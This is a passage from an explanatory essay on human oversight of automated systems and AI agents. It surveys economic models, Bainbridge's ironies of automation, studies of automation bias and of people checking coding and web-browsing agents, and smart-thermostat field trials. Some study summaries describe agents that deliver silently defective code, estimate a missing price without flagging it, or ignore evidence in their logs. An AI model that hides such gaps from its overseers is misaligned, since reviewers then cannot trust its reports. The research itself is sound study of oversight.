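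If devices ask independently, fluctuations in their numbers of questions largely cancel out. With an average of 10,000 questions a day, the standard deviation is about 100. A margin of three standard deviations is 300 questions, or 15 hours of work, which two extra people could handle. The margin grows only with the square root of the workload, so larger fleets need a smaller margin relative to their workload.

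If something like the weather moves every device's rate up or down together, typically by 20%, the standard deviation rises to about 2,000. The same margin then becomes 6,000 questions, which take 300 hours to answer, or about 38 extra people. This margin grows in proportion to the fleet, so a larger company no longer has an advantage.

Real demand can fall between these cases. Hong and colleagues analysed calls to New York City's 311 information line on 96 weekdays in 2017. The variance grew roughly as the average number of calls to the power of 1.21. The power would be 1 if callers were independent and 2 if their calls had a fully shared cause. The square-root rule would understaff such a line, particularly at busy times.

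A shared cause that makes many devices ask at once is worse than this day-to-day variation. Suppose a hard frost leads 5% of the million devices to ask on one day. That adds 50,000 questions to the usual number, or 2,500 hours of work. A team with capacity for 300 extra questions a day would need 167 days to clear the backlog, and by then the answers would be useless. A power cut that turns off every traffic light in a city could similarly overwhelm the people who assist a fleet of driverless cars.

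Answering them all that day would take more than 300 extra people. No company will keep that many on standby for a frost, so the devices need a default for when nobody can answer. By the figures above, a leak sensor should then go back to the single threshold, closing the valve when the chance of a leak is above about 1% and leaving it open otherwise. The frost also makes real leaks more likely, so a reading that indicated a 0.5% chance the day before might now indicate 5%. A sensor that kept the old estimate would leave the valve open in homes where pipes were bursting.

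### Passing exceptions upwards

Economists studied how to handle exceptions long before companies had fleets of devices. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) argues that because it is hard to match problems to the people who can solve them, it makes sense for workers to learn the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who then don't spend their time on routine work.

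*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a model of this kind. Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is also the share of problems they can solve alone. A worker who fails can ask a "solver". Each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. One solver can therefore support n = 1/[h(1 − z)] workers. If h is 0.5, a solver can support 20 workers who each solve 90% of their problems, or 40 who each solve 95%. The same reasoning gives 16,000 leak sensors per person in the fleet above. The formula assumes that solvers are busy all the time, so they would have no time for extra requests during a frost.

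In Ide and Talamàs's model, firms can rent any number of AI agents that all have the same knowledge. "Autonomous" agents can do routine work or act as solvers, who handle the exceptions. If the agents are only as knowledgeable as the workers, they take over routine work and push some people into handling exceptions. The best solvers then support machines, so the remaining human workers get help from less knowledgeable people and produce less. If the agents are as knowledgeable as the solvers, some former solvers move into routine work instead. Machines therefore do not always handle the ordinary cases and leave the exceptions to people, since a sufficiently capable machine could be the one that people consult.

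The most knowledgeable people always gain from autonomous AI in this model, while the least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough. Anyone whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's loses. "Non-autonomous" AI, which can only advise, is better for the least knowledgeable because it helps them without competing for their work. However, total output is lower because some computing power goes unused. A rule that kept machines in an advisory role would thus reduce both inequality and output.

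These results depend on the strong assumptions that firms know exactly how knowledgeable each person is, that nobody's knowledge changes, and that there is always more work than people and machines can do, so nobody is unemployed. In an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job.

The model also places all knowledge on one scale, so a solver knows everything that the worker knows. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and gives people and machines different kinds of knowledge, so together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. This fits the leak sensor better, because the sensor detects that water has been running since three in the morning, while the resident knows that they are filling a paddling pool. Neither ranks above the other, and the sensor should ask about the pool rather than for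 general advice on leaks.

### A good machine and an uninformed person

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) treats staying informed as a choice that takes effort, whereas people in the hierarchy models always use what they know. A company must choose between several projects, some of them so bad that nobody would choose without information. The AI identifies the good projects with probability E, without effort. A worker identifies them with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. The company gives either the AI or the worker the authority to decide, and the other reports what it has found.

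The company and the worker each have a favourite project. The worker's favourite gives the company only a fraction α of its best payoff, and the company's favourite gives the worker a fraction β of theirs. If the AI decides, the worker's effort matters only when the AI fails, so the marginal benefit of effort is proportional to the probability of failure, 1 − E. If the worker decides, effort also lets them replace the AI's choice with their own, and the marginal benefit is proportional to 1 − βE. This is larger than 1 − E unless the worker is just as happy with the AI's choice (β = 1).

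If the cost of effort e is e²/2 and the worker's best payoff is 1, these expressions are also the probabilities that the worker becomes informed. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time and its choice gives the worker half their best payoff, the worker is informed 60% of the time when they have the final say, but only 20% of the time when the AI does. Athey and colleagues describe the danger that workers will "fall asleep at the wheel", which in their model is a reasonable response to a machine that rarely needs help.

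A mediocre AI can therefore be worse than none. When the AI decides, the company's expected payoff, as a share of its best possible payoff, is E + α(1 − E)², where E is the AI's success rate. If α is 0.8, the company gets 0.80 without an AI and only about 0.69 with one that succeeds 37.5% of the time. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time before the company does better than it would without one. This example makes a favorable assumption about the worker, who would always be informed if there were no AI. If the worker's effort responds less strongly to the quality of the AI, every improvement in the AI raises the company's payoff.

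Athey and colleagues discuss several remedies. The company can give the worker the final say, deliberately use a less reliable AI, or choose an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the worker dislikes so much that they make an effort to avoid them. These results are theoretical, and laboratory experiments are needed to measure how many errors people actually catch. But the model includes a drawback that the threshold rule omits, which is that the person's error rate rises as the machine improves. The threshold rule treats that rate as fixed.

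### Bainbridge's ironies

Stronger incentives would help when a worker has chosen not to pay attention, but they would help less when a willing worker can no longer do the job, a problem Bainbridge (1983) describes in *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft.

The argument begins with designers, who automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, an arbitrary collection that may include the hardest tasks. Designers also expect the operator to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

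Taking over from a machine requires physical skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of what is happening, and automation undermines all three. Skilled operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, but skills deteriorate without use, so an operator out of practice may send the process swinging above and below its target. People learn how a plant behaves by controlling it, and they remember best what they use often. Operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

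Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation. Bainbridge adds that early automated plants benefited from operators who had learned under manual control. Later operators would lack that experience, so a system could look safe for years before their lack of skill became apparent.

Watching the system is no easier. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Alarms can monitor the system, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company uses a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person can't check its decisions as they happen, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

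Bainbridge suggests that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Training should cover general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Systems should fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Nobody should build a process that can fail within seconds, with unacceptable consequences, if no reliable automatic response is possible.

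Bainbridge supports individual steps with earlier studies but doesn't measure how often the whole chain occurs. The argument is strongest where taking over requires a practised skill. A resident who looks under a sink for a puddle needs little practice, and closing a valve is the kind of simple, cheap shutdown that Bainbridge would automate. A technician who has to restart a hospital's heating by hand is much more like Bainbridge's plant operator.

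Bainbridge's argument implies that a person's average accuracy is a poor guide for the threshold rule, because the machine refers only the cases it couldn't settle. Someone who is right in 98% of all cases may do much worse on those. The number of questions also affects accuracy, since people tire when they get too many and lose practice when they get too few. A company that asks fewer questions to save time might therefore get less reliable answers to the ones it still asks.

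### Whose costs count

The leak sensor's 1% threshold is calculated by adding up everyone's losses as if one person paid them all. An insurer that pays for water damage but not for inconvenience would want the valve to close at the slightest suspicion of a leak. A homeowner who pays only the first 500 dollars of damage would set the threshold at 50/550, or about 9%. A neutral planner would also set it at about 9% if the resident used a dialysis machine at home and a needless shut-off cost them 500 dollars instead of 50.

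The price of a question depends on who answers it. If residents answer, the manufacturer pays nothing for their time. If it then sets the price at zero, the lower limit of the band also falls to zero, and the sensor asks about every drip. If the manufacturer has to pay its own staff to answer, it has a reason to ask less often, even when the resident would rather be asked than risk a flood.

The economic models also leave out some people's interests. Athey and colleagues judge each arrangement by the company's payoff and assume that the worker stays in the job, so an AI that antagonises the worker can count as a good design. Ide and Talamàs count wages as well as output, but their model doesn't include tenants, patients or neighbours affected by a machine's decisions.

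People may also want to be asked even when the machine would have guessed correctly. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) partly accounts for this by treating a change in the machine's permissions as one reason an answer can be valuable. A designer could go further and include the value of agency in the rule as a charge for acting without consent, though only the resident can say how large the charge should be. If a resident would pay 20 dollars to stop the sensor from closing the valve without asking, the upper limit of the band rises from 18% to 26%. At 205 dollars, the sensor should never close the valve on its own.

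Lookout let its users enter their own values for each outcome or set the two thresholds directly. That works for one person's calendar. If a single valve supplies twelve flats, there are twelve sets of values, and someone has to decide how to combine them before the sensor can use the rule.

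## Laboratory experiments on people who supervise machines

The leak sensor calculations assumed, without evidence, that the resident had an error rate of 5% or 20%. Psychologists have measured such rates since the 1940s by asking people to supervise a device and arranging for something to go wrong. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of success in these experiments: taking over when the machine fails, detecting its errors, and, most demanding, performing better with the machine than either person or machine could alone.

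### Watching a machine that usually works

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in its simplest form in 1948. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank clock face one small step a second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display is based on research of this kind.

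Mackworth's volunteers only had to keep watch, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people other work to do at the same time. In a simulated flight, they steered and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored the gauges, and they had to step in whenever it missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, people whose program caught a constant share of faults noticed far fewer of its misses than people whose program caught a varying share.

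Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe such an experiment with 24 adults in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants the program caught 14 in every block, for others it caught 9, and for the rest it alternated between the two. After the fourth block, people in the alternating condition caught more than 80% of the faults that the program had missed. Detection stayed low in both constant conditions and did not differ significantly between them. For the last 20 minutes the program stopped working. People in the constant conditions then improved, but did not catch up with the alternating group.

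This result fits poorly with Athey and colleagues' model, in which people pay less attention as the machine gets better. People became about as complacent with a poor but predictable program as with a good one, although the experiment had so few participants in each condition that it could have missed a real difference. The instructions probably contributed to the complacency too, because the researchers had told everyone to focus on steering and fuel. The 1993 paper reports that when monitoring was the only task, people detected faults very efficiently at any level of reliability. Divided attention is therefore the likely cause, and people who supervise a heating system while running a household or a warehouse also have to divide their attention.

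Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied what happens after people know that a machine has failed. Their participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, and then had to continue without it when it failed. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to decide, and people who had kept some control of the task lost less of that understanding. The experiment was too short for Bainbridge's explanation, fading skills, to account for the results. They support the explanation that people who only watch decisions take in less than people who make them. A laboratory session can't show whether skills also decay over years.

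### Missed events and wrong advice

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka counts two kinds of automation bias separately. People make omission errors when they miss an event because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors when they follow its wrong instruction.

In the first experiment, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map, spread over about 67 minutes. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It was right on 88 events, gave no prompt on six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

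Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, while students who never had an aid missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

Over all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly 88.67 times on average and the unaided students 83.68 times, so the aid did more good than harm, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated results from this research as a warning about cockpit design. It is worrying, however, that the aided students, who also had accurate gauges, averaged less than one correct response more than the 88 they would have achieved by always obeying the aid.

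The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Designers who publish a machine's error rate may therefore be correcting a belief that didn't cause the problem.

Students have little reason to care about a simulated aircraft, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a similar test with pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making some of them formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that comparison was post hoc, and careful pilots may feel more accountable. Some pilots also remembered warning signs that the simulator had never shown, which is a reason for caution about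 what people recall after an accident.

A meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and found that the more of a task a machine performs, the better people do in routine operation and the worse they do when it fails. The losses were most likely once automation moved from the stage of analysing information to the stage of choosing the action. For example, a system that shows where a leak might be is less likely to weaken its supervisor's response to a failure than one that decides to close the valve.

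Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It fell short on tasks that called for a decision and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Adding a person to a superior machine's decisions therefore tends to reduce accuracy, though an average over such different tasks is a weak guide to any particular job. The experiments also predate today's software agents.

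### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

A reviewer can check a gauge reading against a known correct answer. Hiring and lending recommendations are harder to check because they can predict performance well and still discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who worked mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct such recommendations.

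Researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train two AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used data that included gender and nationality, while the "fair" AI left them out. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these people, presented as applicants, and chose one from each pair. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected the AI's prediction, and the researchers warned the generic group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate.

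EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either much. Even when the AI's overall grade favoured an applicant by two points, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

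Yet this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Those who worked alone favoured women over men. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, participants discriminated against women. The fair AI didn't remove bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences affected their choices equally with either AI or none.

A reviewer looking at one pair of applicants at a time would have had trouble noticing any of this, because they could find a defensible reason for every choice. The reversal for women emerges from more than 5,700 choices, and each professional in the generic group made 12 of them. The fuller report, JRC (2025), therefore recommends that organisations audit the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and review overrides for bias, which is different from approving each recommendation.

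Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time. That advantage may be overstated, because the researchers tested their models by cross-validation on the original applicants, without a separate test group. In later interviews and workshops, 13 participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for guidance on when to override. The stakes were a few euros and the "job" was adding numbers, so the experiment can't show how strongly a bank's staff would resist a recommendation about a real loan.

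Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, while these professionals barely followed advice. One likely reason is that the students were also operating a joystick and had no prior views about the gauges, whereas the professionals had time to think and firm views about applicants. An error rate measured in one job therefore shouldn't be used in the threshold rule for another.

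### People who oversee software agents

A software agent takes a goal, carries out many steps and returns finished work, so its supervisor often sees only the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check such work. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the defect was silent: the code passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions made clear that the check covered only basic functions.

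Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test, so laziness probably doesn't explain this. In one task, the program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily expose that defect, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should come to zero.

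The researchers identified where each failed attempt went wrong. In six of the 43 failures, the participant relied on the compulsory test. In 23 they made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code, and in five they tested for some other problem. In another five they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it, and in four they recognised it but didn't manage to fix it. In most failures, therefore, the participants saw no evidence of the defect because they hadn't checked where it could show.

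Oversight is hard to measure from outside. Keystroke rates, cursor movements and heart rate didn't distinguish successful reviewers from unsuccessful ones, and eye movements didn't do so reliably. Successful reviewers did spend more of their time not typing, 62% against 43% for unsuccessful ones, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged its reviewers by how busy they looked could therefore reward the wrong ones.

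Skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall 39% should not be treated as a general rate for human reviewers.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found similar trouble with an agent that browses the web. They ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached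 the right figure.

The agent displayed a log of its steps, but participants found it long and repetitive, so the second study compared three shorter displays. With a flowchart of the agent's actions, people recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, although the tasks differed between displays and the list took longer to review. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a summary of a sensible plan doesn't show whether one of its steps was badly executed.

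For the third study, the researchers built a new display around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their direction is a problem for any company that would judge such a display by whether its users feel in control.

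The evidence a reviewer needs is often available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model classified the records and no human overseer took part, so the result shows only that the evidence existed. To find it in time, a reviewer would have to read the log while the agents worked, which is much of the effort the agents were supposed to save.

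Laboratory tasks usually begin when the agent is ready to work or has already finished. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers start overseeing an agent earlier, when they configure it and plan its work, and keep checking it as it works. An experiment that tests only the final review leaves out the stage at which a person could have prevented the error, so it may underestimate what experienced people can do.

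### When errors are rare

All these experiments needed machines that failed often. The program in the 1992 flight simulation missed at least one fault in eight, Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the coding agent delivered defective code in four tasks out of six. One programmer who had failed a task in the first round suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second. Few people are this suspicious of an everyday device such as a thermostat.

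Suppose that a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer catches 60% of its errors and wrongly objects to 2% of its sound decisions. In 100,000 decisions there are 100 errors, and the reviewer catches 60 of them. There are also 99,900 sound decisions, and the reviewer objects to 1,998 of those. Only 60 of the 2,058 objections are right, or about 3%. The same reviewer would look far better in a laboratory:

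| The machine errs once in | Correct objections per 100,000 decisions | Wrong objections per 100,000 decisions | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 decisions | 7,500 | 1,750 | 81% |
| 100 decisions | 600 | 1,980 | 23% |
| 1,000 decisions | 60 | 1,998 | 3% |
| 10,000 decisions | 6 | 2,000 | 0.3% |

If every objection to a correct machine decision led to a wrong one, bad decisions would rise from 100 to 2,038. The reviewer would still be worth having if an uncaught error did more than about 33 times as much harm as a wrong override. That may well be true when the error involves a burst pipe, but it is unlikely to be true when a room is one degree too cold.

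An organisation could instead send every objection to a second reviewer. If that person were equally accurate and judged independently, they would uphold 36 correct objections and about 40 wrong ones. The organisation would avoid nearly all the wrong overrides but catch only 36% of the errors. For half of a single reviewer's objections to be right, that reviewer could wrongly object to only about 0.06% of sound decisions, rather than 2%.

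The calculation uses the same reviewer accuracy at every error rate, which is optimistic. At one decision a minute, a reviewer would meet an error about once in 17 hours of work, and Mackworth's volunteers were already missing more signals after half an hour. A reviewer who learned that 97 of every 100 objections had been mistaken might also stop objecting. An ordinary experiment can't directly test how reviewers perform at this error rate, because most participants would finish before the first error appeared.

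### Remedies and what they cost

Skitka's second experiment compared several remedies, with 144 students working alone or in pairs on the same kind of simulated flight. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the aid made no difference. Neither did adding a second crew member, who also had arithmetic to do because real co-pilots have other duties. Students told in training that they must verify every instruction followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, which wasn't significantly better than the 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. Training that described automation bias and how to avoid it lowered the average to 2.59, the best result but still more than two in five. Such training is inexpensive and worth doing, but it had no effect on missed events.

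Showing people their own mistakes may work better. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had performed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They didn't check more often, but they aimed their checks better and recognised more of the defects the checks exposed. Practice could explain some of the gain. Their confidence also stayed about as high as before, so they still couldn't tell which of their approvals needed rechecking.

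Another idea is to plant known faults among a machine's real outputs to keep reviewers alert, but the effect might not last long. In the coding experiment, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If alertness does fade that fast, an organisation would have to plant a fault before nearly every case, and its reviewers would spend about half their time on fakes. It would also need a reliable way to keep the planted faults from taking effect.

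Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people who were given an explanation of how an algorithm worked and several rounds to learn still didn't learn to disregard its poor recommendations. Walter (2023) argues that organisations should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that the overseers prevent harm in the case at hand. That standard is hard to meet when errors are rare, because the proof would take thousands of decisions to collect.

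Making people decide first addresses a different problem, that advice can stop them from forming their own view. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared plain explanations with designs that made people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them least. They also take time on every decision, including the great majority in which the machine was right.

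The biggest drawback of careful checking may be the time it takes. In the coding experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. They spent some of the extra five minutes on repairs. But if careful checking added five minutes to every output and one output in 1,000 was faulty, reviewers would spend about 83 extra hours for each faulty output they received, and they would still miss some of the faults.

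## Field experiments on overrides in homes, shops and warehouses

In field experiments in homes and shops, researchers rarely know the right answer, so they can't count wrong overrides as they would in a laboratory. Instead, they usually compare something that a company already records, such as electricity use, packing time or profit. They can measure quite accurately the losses that overrides cause for a company or the grid, but they have more difficulty judging whether the people who made the overrides were right. The results of three experiments with home energy systems seem to conflict even on how much people override, though much of the conflict comes from differences in what the systems did.

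### Overriding one's own schedule

Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, tested an early smart thermostat in California. Recruiters approached people at malls, markets and festivals, and 1,385 households volunteered. All owned their homes and had central air conditioning, a smartphone and fast internet. A random half were offered a free smart thermostat with professional installation, and 73% of those ended up with one. The other half kept their old thermostats. The new device followed a weekly schedule that residents programmed and could override at the wall, on a website or by phone. When they chose their settings, it also showed them what similar households had chosen.

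Over 18 months of data, the thermostat lowered electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70% in the homes that installed it. Engineers' models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. The gas result contradicts the prediction, because its margin of error runs from a saving of about 2% to an increase of about 6%, which excludes a 4.0% saving. A 1.3% electricity saving remains possible, since the paper's standard errors imply a margin of error of almost 4% in either direction.

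Nearly all residents programmed a schedule, at least half of them on the day of installation, and their average settings were slightly more frugal than the US Department of Energy recommends. But they overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually to get more heating or cooling. Brandon and colleagues conclude that these overrides explain the missing savings.

That is plausible, but the random assignment doesn't test it. The log of overrides covers 372 homes over about seven months, all with the new thermostat. Nobody knows how often the control group adjusted their old ones. Some engineering simulations assume that people with ordinary thermostats keep the same temperature day and night. If the control households were already turning theirs down at bedtime, the new schedules could save less energy, with or without overrides.

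Brandon and colleagues also compared different kinds of users with the control group. Households that programmed more settings than the median used about 8% less gas than the controls, and the top tenth used about 19% less, which is close to the savings manufacturers advertise. The researchers warn against treating this as cause and effect, since people who program a thermostat diligently may also save energy in other ways. The tenth of households that overrode most used about 32% more gas than the controls, but they may have been at home more. Those that overrode least didn't save a significant amount.

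Some of the overrides were probably planned. A small number of households scheduled about 55°F every morning, which effectively turned the heating off, and then overrode it at a different time each afternoon or evening. They presumably knew when they would leave the house but not when they would be back. A schedule that always warmed the rooms at five would have wasted gas whenever they came home at eight. Yet in the log, their approach appears as a wasteful daily override that raised the setting by more than 10°F.

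### Who has to press the button

People tend to stay with the option they get if they do nothing, which economists call the default effect. The effect is large in electricity programmes. Meredith Fowlie and colleagues (2021) studied a plan in Sacramento with higher prices at peak times. About a fifth of households joined when they had to sign up, while more than nine in ten stayed when the utility enrolled them and they could opt out.

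In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) studied whether households would use less electricity at particular peaks, a choice that came up several times a month. They worked with a Canadian utility and about 1,000 households for 17 months. About 600 of the households were in demand response programmes and were told of three-hour "peak events" 21 hours ahead and again two hours ahead. A household could earn C$1 for using 10% less than usual, C$2 for 30% less and C$3 for 50% less, with higher rewards for large cuts on some evenings. The average household used about 5.4 kWh in three hours, so it had to cut 2.7 kWh to earn the C$3.

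Households in one programme let the utility turn down their electric heating, switch off the water heater and delay car charging, but could cancel any of these changes. A second group had the same equipment but had to operate it themselves through an app, and a third had no remote controls and made the changes by hand. During demand-reduction events, electricity use fell by 26.3% in the utility-controlled group, 4.8% in the app group and 5.3% in the manual group. With the same equipment, the reduction was therefore more than five times as large when the utility made the cuts by default, and the app brought no measurable gain over manual control.

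These figures need some care because the participants were partly self-selected. Bailey and colleagues randomly assigned 1,661 eligible households to an offer of one of the three programmes or to one of two comparison groups that had no events. Of the households offered each programme, 42% joined the utility-controlled one, 48% the app one and 59% the manual one. Some of the others had wanted to join, but the installation did not go ahead. Participants in the three programmes were still alike in their earlier electricity use and most other recorded characteristics.

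Each household had its own fully random schedule of events. The 26.3% is therefore a sound estimate of an event's effect in homes that had accepted utility control, but the comparison between programmes is a little weaker. Bailey and colleagues also calculated the cuts across everyone who received an offer, assigning imaginary events to those who never joined. These cuts were 13.7%, 3.7% and 2.8%, so the cut under utility control was still nearly four times that under the app.

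Most people in the app and manual programmes seem to have ignored most events. Only about a fifth of these households individually showed a clear reduction, compared with 80% of those under utility control. Use fell by about 2% on event days when nobody opened the app and by about 6% when somebody did. Under utility control, it fell by 22% even in homes where nobody looked at the app. Doubling the top reward from C$3 to C$6 made no significant difference. The few households that matched the best results under utility control looked at their app on more than half of all days.

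Using the app required more effort than pushing a button, which is how Bailey and colleagues describe the obstacle. Households couldn't schedule the water heater or car charger to switch off for an event. Someone had to switch it off shortly before or during the event, then remember to switch it back on unless they had set a time for that. An app that let households agree the day before and then controlled the devices automatically might have had a much better response. The experiment is strong evidence about this app and these rewards, but weaker evidence that people will not act at all.

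When the utility controlled their devices, households opted out for only about 4% of the devices in events. Thermostats accounted for 90% of those opt-outs, probably because people notice a cold room but not a water tank that heats up three hours late.

Much of the electricity saved during an event was used soon afterwards. In the two hours after an event, homes under utility control used about 23% more than usual while tanks and rooms warmed up again. If normal use is the same in every hour, this extra use cancelled nearly 60% of the saving. That may not matter to a utility that has to get through a three-hour peak, as long as it staggers the end of the event so that the homes don't create a new peak.

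### A thermostat that follows the price

Most households in Ontario pay different electricity prices at different hours, with the highest on summer weekdays from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. In 2019 the thermostat maker Ecobee released software that could cool a house before the expensive hours and let it warm up during them. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, used the release as an experiment. They analysed 2,133 thermostats with motion sensors, of which 1,319 belonged to customers whom Ecobee had randomly selected and encouraged to turn the software on.

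Customers limit how much the software may change the temperature by choosing a level from 1 to 5. The default is 4, and level 1 turns the price feature off. At the other levels, the software raises the temperature setting by between 1°F and 4°F during expensive hours. It makes these adjustments automatically within the customer's limit, and anyone can still override them at the thermostat or by phone.

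About 80% of the encouraged customers enrolled, but only 367 of the 1,319 got the price feature running. It stayed off until they named their electricity supplier and confirmed that they paid time-of-use prices, and many skipped those steps or gave up. In this case the default reduced the use of automation. More than 90% of Ontario households pay such prices, so Ecobee could have reached many more of them by assuming they did unless they said otherwise.

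In homes where the feature was on, air-conditioning compressors ran 88% less during the six expensive hours, or about 44 minutes less in total. Across everyone who received the encouragement, the reduction was only about a fifth. Blonz and colleagues did not have the households' electricity bills, so they estimated from the typical size of air conditioners in Ontario that the feature saved a household C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day, or C$20 to C$27 over the summer.

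Unlike most researchers in this field, they also tried to measure discomfort. They defined it as the gap between the actual temperature and the household's usual setting for that hour in July, counted only when a motion sensor had detected somebody. Discomfort rose by about 0.2°F on average in the expensive hours. In the third of households that were most often at home, it rose by 0.5 to 0.6°F between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., while the others had no significant increase. The software saved energy in both kinds of home, so people who were out all day saved energy with almost no added discomfort. However, the measure assumes that everyone in a house prefers the same temperature, so it gives no extra weight to someone who can't bear the heat, such as a frail grandparent.

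People overrode the software by turning the temperature down during the expensive hours on only about 5% of summer days, more often in hot weather. Each override cancelled the software's change completely while it lasted, but there were too few to affect the overall saving much. By the following January, 72% of people had never moved away from the level they first chose, and only 7% had turned the feature off after trying it. Blonz and colleagues take this as a sign that the savings will continue in later summers, but a second summer would be a better test because few people in Ontario think about air conditioning in January.

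### Why the three results can all hold

The three experiments differ in what the system did, why it did it and what the researchers measured.

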